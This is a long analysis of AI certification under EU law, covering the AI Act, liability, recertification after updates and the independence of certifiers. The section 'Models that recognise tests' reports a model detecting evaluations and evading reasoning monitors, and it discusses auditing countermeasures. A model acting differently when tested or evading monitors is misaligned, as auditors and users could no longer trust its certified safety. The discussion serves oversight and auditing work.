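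Under discrimination law, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. An auditor can measure the disadvantage, but has to know the deployer's aim and alternatives to judge whether the rule is justified. A fire service may be able to defend a strength test that excludes more women than men, but an office could not defend using the same test to hire accountants.

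The AI Act leaves some of these questions to the deployer. In their fundamental rights impact assessments, public authorities and lenders that use credit scores must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could cause and what they will do if things go wrong. The amendment lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment they may already have made under data protection law. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire, which will save time but may lead deployers to treat a difficult judgement as a form to fill in. No outside body has to approve the completed assessment.

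A certificate can supply facts for a judgement about legal compliance. It can report error rates for different groups, whether the provider looked for a less discriminatory model, and whether staff can overrule the system. A deployer or judge can use these facts without accepting the certifier's opinion on whether using the system is justified.

### Liability for a certified product

If certified software injures someone, the EU's product liability rules apply. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

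Suppose a hospital uses software certified to miss fewer than 1 per cent of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software misses one patient, who suffers permanent injury. The court will ask whether the software provided the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The low error rate helps the manufacturer, since no doctor or program detects every case. It helps much less if the software missed this patient because it misread an ordinary laboratory report. That error might count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume a defect unless the manufacturer could show otherwise.

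The directive's presumptions favour the injured person. If the patient proves that the software violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the software is defective. The directive contains no corresponding presumption that compliant software is safe. The manufacturer can escape liability if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, for instance if the law required the harmful design. Following a voluntary standard would probably not be enough to escape liability.

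The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A certificate is weak evidence for this, because an examiner can miss a fault that others would have known how to find.

The documentation behind the certificate may even help the patient. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. Disclosed risk management records might show that the manufacturer knew about the misread reports and decided that the risk was acceptable. Keeping poorer records for this reason would be a mistake, since the records might instead show that the manufacturer had tested for the problem and fixed it.

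Jacobs and colleagues advise providers to look for gaps in the assessment procedure when they estimate their liability. They warn that a completed conformity assessment is often not enough to conclude that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

### Data protection certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows certification of processing operations, meaning what an organisation does with personal data. For a credit agency, this could include collecting payment records, calculating scores and sending them to lenders. A data protection authority or an accredited certifier can issue the certificate, which is valid for up to three years.

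Under the GDPR, the certificate does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. It can serve as one piece of evidence of compliance, and an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine. A certificate for the agency's processing does not certify the AI model or cover what a lender does with the score. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, apart from a few special provisions such as the one on testing for bias.

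Cybersecurity is where lawmakers have gone furthest in letting one assessment count for another. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A paragraph added to the AI Act in 2026 applies to high-risk systems covered by both laws. Such a system is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, and if the declaration of conformity under that law covers the protection the AI Act requires.

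To meet the last condition, a declaration must cover attacks that tamper with an AI system's training data or feed it inputs designed to mislead it. A declaration that covers passwords and software updates but not these attacks would not be enough. In a recital, the European Union explains that the rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act and was repeated to make it easier to find. The amendment therefore gives companies clarity but no new exemption. The rule does not affect the AI Act's other requirements, so a secure system may still be inaccurate or unfair.

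### A credit score with all its papers in order

Suppose a credit agency sells a score for consumer loans. The technical documentation is complete, the risk records are up to date and the declaration is signed. An independent certifier has confirmed the score's accuracy and its error rates by group, and the agency has a GDPR certificate for its processing. A lender buys the score and automatically rejects everyone below 50 points, including an applicant for an €8,000 loan who has 46 points and has never missed a payment.

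These papers don't even show who made the decision. The GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The agency may therefore need a legal basis for an automated decision because of how the lender uses its score. The same certified score might not raise this problem if another lender had an employee properly consider each application, with the score as one factor among several.

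The lender may also have discriminated against the applicant. Suppose the certifier tested the score with a cut-off of 40 points, which excluded 6 per cent of creditworthy applicants from an ethnic minority and 5 per cent of other creditworthy applicants. At the lender's cut-off of 50, the figures are 19 and 11 per cent. The certificate is accurate, but the lender's higher cut-off widened the gap from one percentage point to eight. A court would ask why the lender needed the higher cut-off, and whether it could have limited its losses in a less harmful way, for instance by considering rent payments.

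Whether a system is lawful may also depend on the country. EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in access to services such as loans, but protection against age discrimination in lending depends largely on national law. A credit score that gives older people fewer points could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

A Finnish case shows that accurate predictions may not be a defence to a discrimination claim. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit based on statistics about people of his sex, age, language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. A certificate confirming that these characteristics predicted missed payments would not have shown that the refusal was lawful.

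The applicant can ask for an explanation, but the technical documentation will not contain one, because it describes the system and is written for authorities. Under the AI Act, the lender must explain the role the score played and the main reasons for the decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

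Finally, the applicant may want compensation. The product liability directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan. It does not affect other claims, so the applicant could still sue under data protection or discrimination law. The agency's papers would be useful evidence in either case but would not decide it.

### Legal certainty and private judgement

Despite these open questions, the presumption of conformity is valuable to companies. A small provider that wants to sell in 27 countries cannot ask each authority in advance what counts as an adequate test or a complete log. With a precise standard, the provider knows what to do, and authorities are more likely to treat similar products alike. The European Commission points out that EU product law has left technical details to standards since 1985.

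Critics object that the people who write those details are making law. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that complained to the Ombudsman, relied on James Elliott Construction, a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The group concluded that standard-setting must meet the rule-of-law requirements of openness and accountability. It complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.

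The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus. It said it checks the procedure and whether a standard matches the law, but has no power to interfere with the technical content. However, seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It has also decided that its own staff will do the final review of the AI standards, instead of the outside consultants it has often used for other products. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

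If a standard limits how unequally a credit score may treat two groups, that limit is both technical content and law, so the Commission's distinction between the two does not apply. If the Commission may not interfere with the limit, private experts will have decided a legal question.

Courts can correct such a decision, whether it comes from a standard or from the provider. In the Dublin case, the Court also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit for sale under national contract law. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a person refused a small loan is unlikely to pay a lawyer to challenge a certified score. For most applicants, the judgement of the provider, the standards committee or the certifier will be final in practice.

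A certifier should not write "complies with EU law" on a certificate about a credit score, because it would be claiming more authority than it has. It should list the provisions it checked and the system version and score cut-off it tested. It should also state what it did not examine, such as whether a lender may lawfully refuse a loan on the basis of the score.

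## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A certificate that names the tested version of a system is out of date once the provider releases the next version. For a system that keeps learning in use, this can happen within days. Heesen and colleagues proposed several remedies in 2020, and the AI Act includes its own versions of some of them.

### Renewal at regular intervals

In the 2020 white paper, the certifier first examines the system at delivery, as with other technical products. Systems that keep learning, above all those in especially critical uses, are certified again when they enter service and then examined at regular intervals, much as cars are inspected in Germany. Recertification is also compulsory after a recall. The intervals can be longer if the system has shown no irregularities, or if someone can prove that further learning cannot make it less safe.

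The comparison with cars fits only partly. Brakes wear out slowly and in known ways, so a car that passed its last inspection has probably not become dangerous overnight, but a learning system can get much worse in a week if someone connects a faulty data source. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two inspections, it lasts on average half the interval before an inspector can find it. Extending the interval from one year to two therefore raises the average delay from six months to twelve.

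A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody could have noticed a fault. Factory staff can recheck painted parts, so two years without a reported fault are some evidence that inspection software works. Rejected job applicants seldom find out that the software was wrong, so a hiring tool could be given a longer interval because nobody could complain. Proof that learning cannot do harm would be a much better reason for a longer interval, but developers can rarely provide it for a neural network.

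Heesen and colleagues would also make renewal less thorough than the first examination. Tests of single components, or benchmark results from the manufacturer, might be enough. That is reasonable after a small change, but a manufacturer that picks its own benchmark can choose one that doesn't measure what has got worse.

### Comparing the system with a frozen version

Another proposal, which the white paper calls a freeze procedure, is to preserve an old version of the system and compare it with the current one. The examiner gives both versions the same cases and compares individual answers as well as totals, because two versions that each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases may make the same 50 mistakes or disagree on as many as 100 cases.

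The comparison works best with two sets of cases, one from when the system was first certified and one from the present. Suppose paint-inspection software has kept learning for two years while the factory has switched from blue parts to red ones. The table gives invented error rates for this example.

| | Cases from the original period | Cases from this year |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 1% | 4% |
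| Current version | 3% | 1.5% |

The frozen version has not changed, so its error rate must have risen because the parts changed. The current version does much better than the frozen one on this year's parts, so the learning has helped. But it now makes three times as many mistakes on the older kind of part, which an examiner who used only this year's cases would have missed. The extra mistakes hardly matter if the factory has stopped making that kind of part, but they matter a great deal if the software company sells the current version, under the same certificate, to a factory that still makes it.

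This comparison requires the provider to keep the old model, the software around it and the old cases in working order. Heesen and colleagues also want companies to keep their documentation of the training data for later renewals. The comparison only shows what has changed, so a fault that both versions share will stay hidden if nobody knows the right answers.

### Recertifying only the changed parts

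According to Heesen and colleagues, certification can be so expensive and laborious that makers of conventional software sometimes forgo improvements. The researchers therefore want to avoid recertifying a whole system after every update. If a carmaker improves its lane-keeping assistant, or the vision system that detects pedestrians, the certifier might examine only that component. Manufacturers would have to build their systems from modules that they can replace and test separately.

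The white paper itself raises the objection that components interact. Suppose a car brakes when its vision system is at least 80 per cent confident that it has seen a pedestrian. A new version of the vision system recognises more pedestrians but reports lower confidence, often 75 per cent. The new version passes the vision system's test with a better result than the old one, but the car now brakes too late, even though the brakes have not changed.

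A certifier can reduce this risk by testing the connections between the new component and all the others. A system of ten components has 45 pairs, and replacing one component affects only nine of them, so partial recertification still saves work. But some effects appear only when three or more components work together, so the certifier still has to test the complete system. Elsewhere in the white paper, Heesen and colleagues make this test a minimum requirement even for less critical uses.

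### Whether a process certificate outlasts the changes

Heesen and colleagues think a good certificate should stay valid however the data or technology changes, and that a process certificate could do this.

A certificate about past work stays true when the system changes, but it may not be very helpful. If the developers of a hiring tool tested the 2024 version carefully, that will always be true, but an employer using the 2026 version learns little from it. A certificate about the company's procedure for updates is more useful. It should stay valid only as long as staff follow the procedure, so it needs renewal too, and the auditor has to come back to check the records of recent updates.

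A process certificate probably stays valid longer than a system certificate. A company that tested its March update properly is likely to do the same in September, whereas the March test results may no longer apply to the software. This claim is weakest for a system that learns in use, because the system can change without any developer following a procedure, and what matters then is whether someone is monitoring it.

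### Expiry and substantial modification

The AI Act has a form of periodic renewal. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five years for regulated products. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, each after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

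Four years is a long time for software. A four-year certificate issued in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, would be valid until December 2026. The notified body's periodic audits partly make up for this. But a provider that assesses itself, as makers of hiring tools and credit scores may, receives no certificate that could expire. For most of the listed uses, the Act requires no periodic inspection like the one for cars.

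The rule on substantial modification applies to every high-risk system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. After such a change, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the provider does not intend to distribute the new version and only the current deployer will keep using it.

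The Act's recital on this point is stricter than its definition. The definition requires that a change affect compliance, while the recital, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, requires only that it "may affect" compliance, as with a new operating system or software architecture. A provider often can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested it, so a provider that relies on the definition might release first and test later. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law, so it is safer to test first.

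If a notified body issued the certificate under Annex VII, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. This is close to the white paper's partial recertification. Under internal control, the provider itself decides whether an update is substantial.

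Changes that the provider planned in advance are exempt. For systems that keep learning, myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires the provider to have determined the changes to the system and its performance at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The maker of a hiring tool might write that it will retrain the model every month on data from the same sources, release the new version only if the gap between men and women stays below three percentage points, and otherwise return to the previous version. An assessor can judge a plan like that, but should reject one that says only "The model will improve over time", because it would cover almost any change.

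It is less clear whether a provider can plan ahead for an ordinary update, such as replacing one model with another. The definition exempts any change the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. But Article 43(4) and the recital mention only systems that continue to learn, and the recital describes this as adapting automatically. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to a hiring tool.

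| Event | Probable consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the colours of the menu | No new assessment |
| The tool learns within limits assessed beforehand | No new assessment |
| The provider retrains it on new kinds of data, without a plan, and its accuracy becomes doubtful | New assessment |
| The provider starts selling it for deciding on dismissals | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
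| The applicants change but the software does not | No new assessment, but the provider must correct the tool if it no longer complies |

Systems on the market before the rules apply remain exempt only until their design changes significantly. This gives the provider of an old credit-scoring system a reason not to improve it thoroughly, since that would trigger the full set of duties. Some applicants may therefore be assessed by a worse system for longer.

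### Monitoring in use

Post-market monitoring addresses the last row of the table, relying partly on data from deployers. The technical documentation includes the provider's monitoring plan, so authorities can see what the provider promised to measure.

The 2024 text required the Commission to prescribe a template for this monitoring plan. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced the binding template with a voluntary one so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must publish guidance containing the voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. Providers that want to follow it will have little time, and competitors' monitoring plans may be hard to compare.

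How much a provider can find out also depends on whether anyone learns the right answer. A factory can have a person recheck some of the parts that the software approved. A lender sees which of its borrowers default, but never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can therefore tell much more easily when its score has become too generous than when it has become too harsh. The lender can still watch for warning signs, such as a sudden fall in one group's scores. It can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject and see whether they repay, but this costs money.

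### When a changed system is still the same one

The rule on substantial modification raises the old philosophical question of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. Ferrario applies this question to software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce differences between age groups and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

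Ferrario's answer builds on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. On this account, an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same technical function, the same "trustworthiness profile" (the list of commitments that define proper functioning in its setting) and the same "trustworthiness level" (the degree to which it meets them). The new fairness rules and explanations change the hospital system's profile. Unless the provider had planned for them, the system that was certified before launch no longer exists, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

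This helps an assessor know what to compare. The number of lines of code replaced and the product's name do not matter. This approach also matches the Act fairly well, since a change of purpose or an unplanned effect on compliance leads to a new assessment under both.

The third condition causes more trouble. If it is applied strictly, even a tiny fall in accuracy would turn the software into a different system. Ferrario avoids this by combining accuracy, safety and other qualities into a few broad levels, so that only a move between levels, such as from "high" to "medium", makes it a different system. But a move from medium to high would do the same, and the provider would face a reassessment for improving its system. A system could also become a different one without anyone modifying it, if the patients changed and its performance fell. The Act more sensibly treats this case as a fault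 to correct, not as a modification.

A combined score can also hide a loss in one quality when another improves. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one quality may be tolerable if the others remain high. That may be fine for speed and convenience, but it is hard to accept for discrimination, because a woman whom a hiring tool treats unfairly gains nothing from its higher overall accuracy. Certifiers would do better to set a separate minimum for each quality and withdraw the certificate if the system falls below any minimum.

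It can also be unclear whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the software to twelve healthcare institutions. If each institution adapts its copy, evidence from one may not apply to the other eleven, and an authority that finds a fault in one has to decide whether to act against all twelve. The Act has no test for whether copies are the same system when the system is not part of a regulated product. Similar doubts arise when resellers market one system under several names.

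A certificate therefore has to name the purpose, the limits, the exact configuration tested, and the events that will trigger another examination. A hospital could then check whether its own copy is covered. Ferrario doubts that a provider can foresee every permissible change, especially in systems that generate text, so some disputes will remain.

### Systems built on someone else's model

Many companies no longer train their own models but build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a supplier has trained and usually runs on its own computers. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) adapted the Fraunhofer catalogue to such systems. They argue that nobody can prove a foundation model trustworthy in general, because no list of tests could cover its open-ended range of tasks. The ability to recognise people in a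 picture might be used to switch on a porch light or to stop a driverless train, and these uses require very different levels of reliability.

The developer therefore has to define the task and the permitted inputs, analyse the risks of that use and set target values before choosing a model. Public benchmarks can help with the choice, but the developer needs its own test cases to show that the finished application works. Mock and colleagues compare this with AI-written code, which a software team would still put through its usual tests.

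They also want developers to plan tests for after launch, including for when a supplier improves or retrains the underlying model. These tests are essential because a change that improves the model for most customers can make it worse for one. Mock and colleagues note that attempts to improve foundation models in one respect have sometimes made them worse in others. The developer also cannot easily use the freeze procedure, because the old version is on the supplier's computers and the supplier can switch it off.

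Under Article 25(4) of the amended AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a model or other component for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

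Paragraph 2 covers a company that takes over as provider, for instance by turning an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk interviewing tool. The original provider must then hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendment also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by a fine.

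Neither paragraph mentions updates to the model. The Act sets no notice period and does not require a supplier to keep the old version running. Notice of an update seems to count as "necessary information", because without it a provider cannot tell whether its system has undergone a substantial modification. But a small company will not want to argue this with a large supplier after the model has changed, so it should have the agreement specify the model version, the notice period and how long the old and new versions will both be available.

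If the supplier updates the model anyway, the provider remains responsible for the high-risk system. The definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who made the change. If a new model counts as a significant change of design, an update could also end the exemption for an older system. The provider would then have to comply in full at a time it did not choose.

### Models that recognise tests

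Test results are evidence about a system only if it behaves the same way in use as in testing. This is a safe assumption for most software, but it has become less safe for the most capable language models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, describes more signs that the model can tell when someone is evaluating it. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

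A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally does, and it would probably answer a question about an electricity bill the same way whether or not an auditor asked it. The problem is more serious for tests of whether a model will deceive users or break rules, because a model that behaves well only when tested would look the same to an auditor as one that always behaves well. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only measures the test behaviour more precisely. Comparing an old model with a new one can also mislead, because a new model that is better at spotting tests may look safer without being so.

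Auditors can make it harder for the system to recognise a test by using real past enquiries instead of invented ones, and by sending them through the same channel as ordinary traffic. They can also compare the test results with a random sample of what the system did in use. Where the two differ, the certificate should be based on the sample.

### A customer-service system gets a new model

Suppose an internet company's chatbot answers customers' questions using a model that a supplier hosts. A certifier has tested the chatbot on real enquiries and confirmed that fewer than 6 per cent of its answers are wrong. The certificate names the model version, which the supplier now announces it will retire in 90 days.

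The AI Act does not require a new assessment when the model behind an ordinary customer-support chatbot changes. Mock and colleagues, writing about a draft of the Act, placed these chatbots below the high-risk class, with transparency duties but no conformity assessment. The final law treats ordinary ones the same way. The certificate is voluntary, so its own terms decide what happens. Sensible terms would suspend it when the model changes, until the certifier confirms that the new version meets the same criterion.

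The company uses the 90 days to run both models on 1,000 recent enquiries.

| Subject | Enquiries | Wrong answers, old model | Wrong answers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection faults | 800 | 32 | 12 |
| Bills | 150 | 6 | 6 |
| Cancellations | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) |

The new system meets the certificate's criterion more easily than the old one did, but its error rate for cancellations has risen from 4 to 24 per cent. The company had instructed the chatbot to be accommodating. The old model still gave the correct notice period, but the new one follows the instruction more closely and tells some customers that they can leave at once. A filter should have caught these answers, but the company had written it for the old model's typical wording. The model, the instruction and the filter each work roughly as their makers intended, and a certifier who had examined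 only the new model would have found nothing wrong.

The certifier could restrict the certificate to connection faults and bills, where the new version gets 18 of 950 answers wrong (about 2 per cent). The company could then have its staff handle cancellations. Alternatively, the company could rewrite the instruction and the filter. It would then need fresh enquiries about cancellations for the next test, since it has already used these 50 to find the problem. In either case, someone should check a random sample of the chatbot's answers to real customers during the first weeks.

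Without the 90 days' notice, the company would have lost the old model before it could compare the two models. It would have had only the old answers in its logs, and it might have learned of the change from customers who stopped paying because the chatbot had told them they could.

If the company also let the chatbot judge which customers are creditworthy enough to buy a phone in instalments, that new purpose would make the system high-risk and the company its provider. The company would then have to sign a declaration of conformity for a system whose main component the supplier can replace. It should not sign unless the supplier has promised in writing to notify it of any replacement.

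## Checking the certifier and judging whether certificates earn trust

Anyone can set up a company and issue certificates for AI systems. A buyer who relies on a certificate has to trust that the certifier knew how to examine the system and was independent enough to refuse to certify it. Accreditation is a fairly good check on the certifier's knowledge. It is a weaker check on independence, because the company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier.

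### Which standard a certifier has to meet

A national accreditation body assesses the certifier against the international standard for its kind of work. The body's assessors read the certifier's procedures, review old case files and watch its staff carry out an audit.

| Standard | Kind of body | Possible task for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, processes and services | Certify that the tool meets stated requirements |
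| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits and certifies management systems | Certify how the vendor manages its AI work |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Carries out inspections | Report whether an installed tool meets requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests and calibrates | Measure the tool's error rates |

ISO/IEC 17065 bars anyone who evaluated a product from deciding whether to certify it. An examiner who has become friendly with the developers during the evaluation therefore has to convince a colleague who has not. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to return at least once a year and to repeat the full audit before the three-year certificate expires.

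A certifier accredited for one kind of work may be incompetent at another. Jacobs and colleagues point out that inspection bodies are not competent to assess quality management systems (QMS), nor management-system auditors to assess technical systems. A notified body working under Annex VII of the AI Act has to assess both. Neither the EU nor the member states had set a standard for this work, so European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, issued a non-binding recommendation to use ISO/IEC 17065. It reasoned that Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS audit", because reviewing the technical documentation counts as product certification.

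For some boats and radio equipment, product law lets the notified body concentrate on quality assurance, and in those cases the association often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1. The auditors must also prove that they know enough about the product to judge it professionally. Jacobs and colleagues consider this adequate. It may be for the boat itself, but an auditor who knows boats well could still fail to notice that the developers of a collision warning system had tuned it on the test data. The AI Act separately requires notified bodies to have staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data.

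ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. For about a year and a half before that, certifiers could issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any published standard specific to auditors of these systems. The new standard sets out what the audit team has to know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit. The rules on length matter because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to make an audit cheaper is to shorten it. Meeting ISO/IEC 42006 does not qualify a body to test individual AI systems, such as a hiring tool.

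A certifier that calls itself "accredited" on its website may not be accredited for every certificate it sells. It may, for example, hold an accreditation for management systems and also sell an unaccredited certificate for AI products. Accreditation bodies publish the scope of each accreditation, so a buyer can check in a few minutes whether it covers a particular certificate.

### The supply of notified bodies

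A certifier becomes a notified body only when a notifying authority, the national office that supervises such bodies, designates it. Member states had to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law, and six had named neither. Germany, home to several of Europe's large testing organisations, was still waiting for its parliament to pass the necessary law. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* links delays in designating notified bodies for medical devices with AI to member states' lateness in naming these authorities.

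Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and of the activities each may carry out. A provider should check the activities first, because there may be no body on the list that is allowed to assess the provider's kind of system.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment introduced codes for these activities: 11 for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. A notified body needs a suitable combination. To assess software that looks for tumours on X-rays, for example, it would need the codes for medical devices and for images and video. This sensibly prevents a body that has worked only with spreadsheets from assessing a camera system. The weakness is the code for "emerging" technologies, which covers everything the other codes miss, including AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps.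 A body could earn that code through experience with a technology quite different from agents.

The amendment also reduced the paperwork. A certifier that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, provided the product law offers such a procedure. A certifier that already works under several product laws has to apply only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them. Authorities can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

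Existing notified bodies for regulated products may also start assessing AI before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. Their earlier designation must have included a check of their independence, professional integrity and staffing. However, an authority that checked whether a body had enough staff competent to assess pacemakers may not have checked whether any of them understood neural networks.

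The law is unclear about what happens after that date. A recital describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for applying. If the recital is right, the power ends about six months before the AI rules for regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. A body that applied on the last day would have those six months to obtain its designation, and its clients could do little except wait. A manufacturer should ask its notified body well before 2028 whether it has applied and for which codes.

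### The client chooses and pays

Suppose a certifier earns €40,000 a year from a client that will leave if refused a certificate. The certifier notices a fault. If it says nothing, there is a 2 per cent chance that the fault will come to light and cost it €1 million in damages and lost business. The expected loss is €20,000, so on these invented figures the certifier is financially better off keeping quiet. If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, the expected loss would be €100,000, and it would be better off disclosing the fault. Most certifiers are presumably more honest than this calculation assumes, but a system of checks should not depend on their honesty.

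A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditing arrangements can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), describes a different system tested at some of the factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those working under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of pollution than one of an AI system's fairness.

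The AI Office's new role is a small step in this direction. For the few systems whose outside assessment the Office oversees, the provider applies to the Commission instead of picking its own notified body, though it still pays that body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does the work badly. Other providers that need a notified body can generally still choose their own.

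### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company's quality system and examined the design documents, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. The French authorities discovered this in 2010, and a court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

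TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that time it never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel.

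In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law to decide when a careless body owes them compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim.

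The problem with this ruling is that a body that looks only at what the manufacturer shows it will seldom find evidence of fraud, and so will seldom have a duty to look further.

The French courts took longer and reached a different result. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent and was liable to some of the women. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was itself deceived. Patients' compensation depended on the country they sued in, and some waited more than a decade for an answer.

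A software company could repeat PIP's fraud with much less effort. It could submit documents and test results for one model, run a cheaper one for customers, and switch back before each announced audit. An auditor could detect this by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the provider and comparing the answers with those of the certified version. Invoices would help too. If they show that the company has been paying a different supplier from the one whose model is named in the documentation, the auditor should ask for an explanation.

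### Safeguards and their limits

EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act does not require any of the periodic audits under Annex VII to be unannounced. A notified body for AI medical devices will therefore have to make surprise visits, while one for biometric systems may decide not to.

The AI Act also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and the body may not offer consultancy services that conflict with its independence. These rules prevent a certifier from assessing its own advice, but the provider still pays the certifier's fee. Each notified body must also tell the others when it refuses or withdraws an approval, and a provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. A company can still go to a second body after a refusal, but that body should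 know about the refusal.

Notified bodies normally need liability insurance as well. This helps victims, since a small certifier could not compensate thousands of people from its own funds. But the insurer then bears part of the cost of a careless audit, which gives the certifier less reason to be careful unless the insurer charges careless certifiers more.

None of these rules covers a certifier that works outside the Act under a scheme it wrote itself. A buyer can at least ask such a certifier how many applicants it has refused. A low number proves little, because weak applicants may have withdrawn or fixed their products before a decision. But a certifier that will not discuss refusals is a poor choice.

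Another useful check would be to give the same system to several certifiers and compare their verdicts. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reviews of whether certifiers are consistent with one another. Accreditation assessors watch how a certifier works, but this comparison would show whether its verdicts are correct, especially if someone had planted a known fault in the system.

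### Whether labels inform anyone

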